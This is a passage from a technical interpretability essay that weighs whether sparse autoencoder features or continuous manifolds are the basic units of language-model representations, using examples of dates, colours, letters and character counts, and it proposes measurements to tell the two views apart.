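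In response to the evidence for manifolds, Peng and colleagues ran the 366 dates from "January 1" to "December 31" through an SAE and applied PCA to the activation strengths of 12 features for months. The dates formed a structure like the one in the raw embeddings, even though the PCA did not use the features' directions. Eight colour features gave a similar result for 374 colours. Peng and colleagues chose the features by inspection and kept only bright, saturated colours, which removed much of the variation apart from hue.

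The experiment shows that a curved plot is compatible with single features, but both views predict such a plot, because features that tile a true manifold would produce one too. For example, suppose each of 12 single features peaks in the middle of its month and fades linearly to zero by the middle of the next. PCA on the feature strengths puts the dates in a ring in its first two components, even if all the feature directions are perpendicular, because neighbouring months overlap. Those two components explain only 27% of the variance.

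### Where the two views disagree

Bhalla and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the fact that SAEs use many features to represent one manifold, and want geometric objects to be the basic units. The two descriptions are sometimes interchangeable. A fixed group of atoms specifies a shape if we also record which combinations of strengths occur, and a shape in a block can be written as coordinates along the block's directions. But the atomic theory also claims that some of those directions are special and should recur, while in a block only the subspace matters.

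The uniqueness theorem can't settle this for a tiled manifold because it requires every combination of $K$ features to occur, and features for opposite sides of a ring never fire together. The recovery theorem doesn't apply to a hollow ring either. It requires the strengths of active features to fill a whole range of combinations, but on the ring they trace only a curve.

The theory also implies that a concept's contributions can't include both $m$ and $-m$. Each would be a non-negative sum of at most $K$ atoms, so adding them would give zero from at most $2K$ atoms, which the postulate forbids. Atoms therefore can't form a circle centred on the origin, but they can form one shifted away from it, like the cones that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2.

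A clearer test would follow one established manifold through a series of larger SAEs with generous budgets and several random seeds.

| What to measure | If single features are basic | If the shape is basic and SAEs tile it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features | Levels off, at no more than the dimensions they span | Can grow far beyond the manifold's embedding dimension |
| Cosine between neighbouring features | Stays well below 1 | Rises towards 1 |
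| Directions in another run | The same | Shifted along the manifold |

The first two rows could mislead, because SAEs may stop tiling when a concept's intensity varies. The last row is the most informative because, even if tiling stops, a few features that only span a plane could point in different directions in each run. The usual matching threshold, a cosine of 0.7, is too loose for this last row.

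Peng and colleagues report one result close to the second row. For 22 features that detect words by their first letters, the median cosine between their directions fell from 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 features to 0.008 in one with 131,072. They argue that smaller SAEs blend a shared atom into many directions, which would also explain the clusters that direction-based grouping finds. But the larger SAE had twice the budget, and word beginnings aren't a continuous quantity.

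The answer may differ between concepts. Gupta and colleagues' seven separate weekday states would be consistent with seven atoms that happen to lie in circular order. The character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku look more like a shape, because 150 positions lie almost entirely in six dimensions. A six-dimensional space can hold at most six atoms, so if larger SAEs kept adding features within it, those features couldn't all be atoms.
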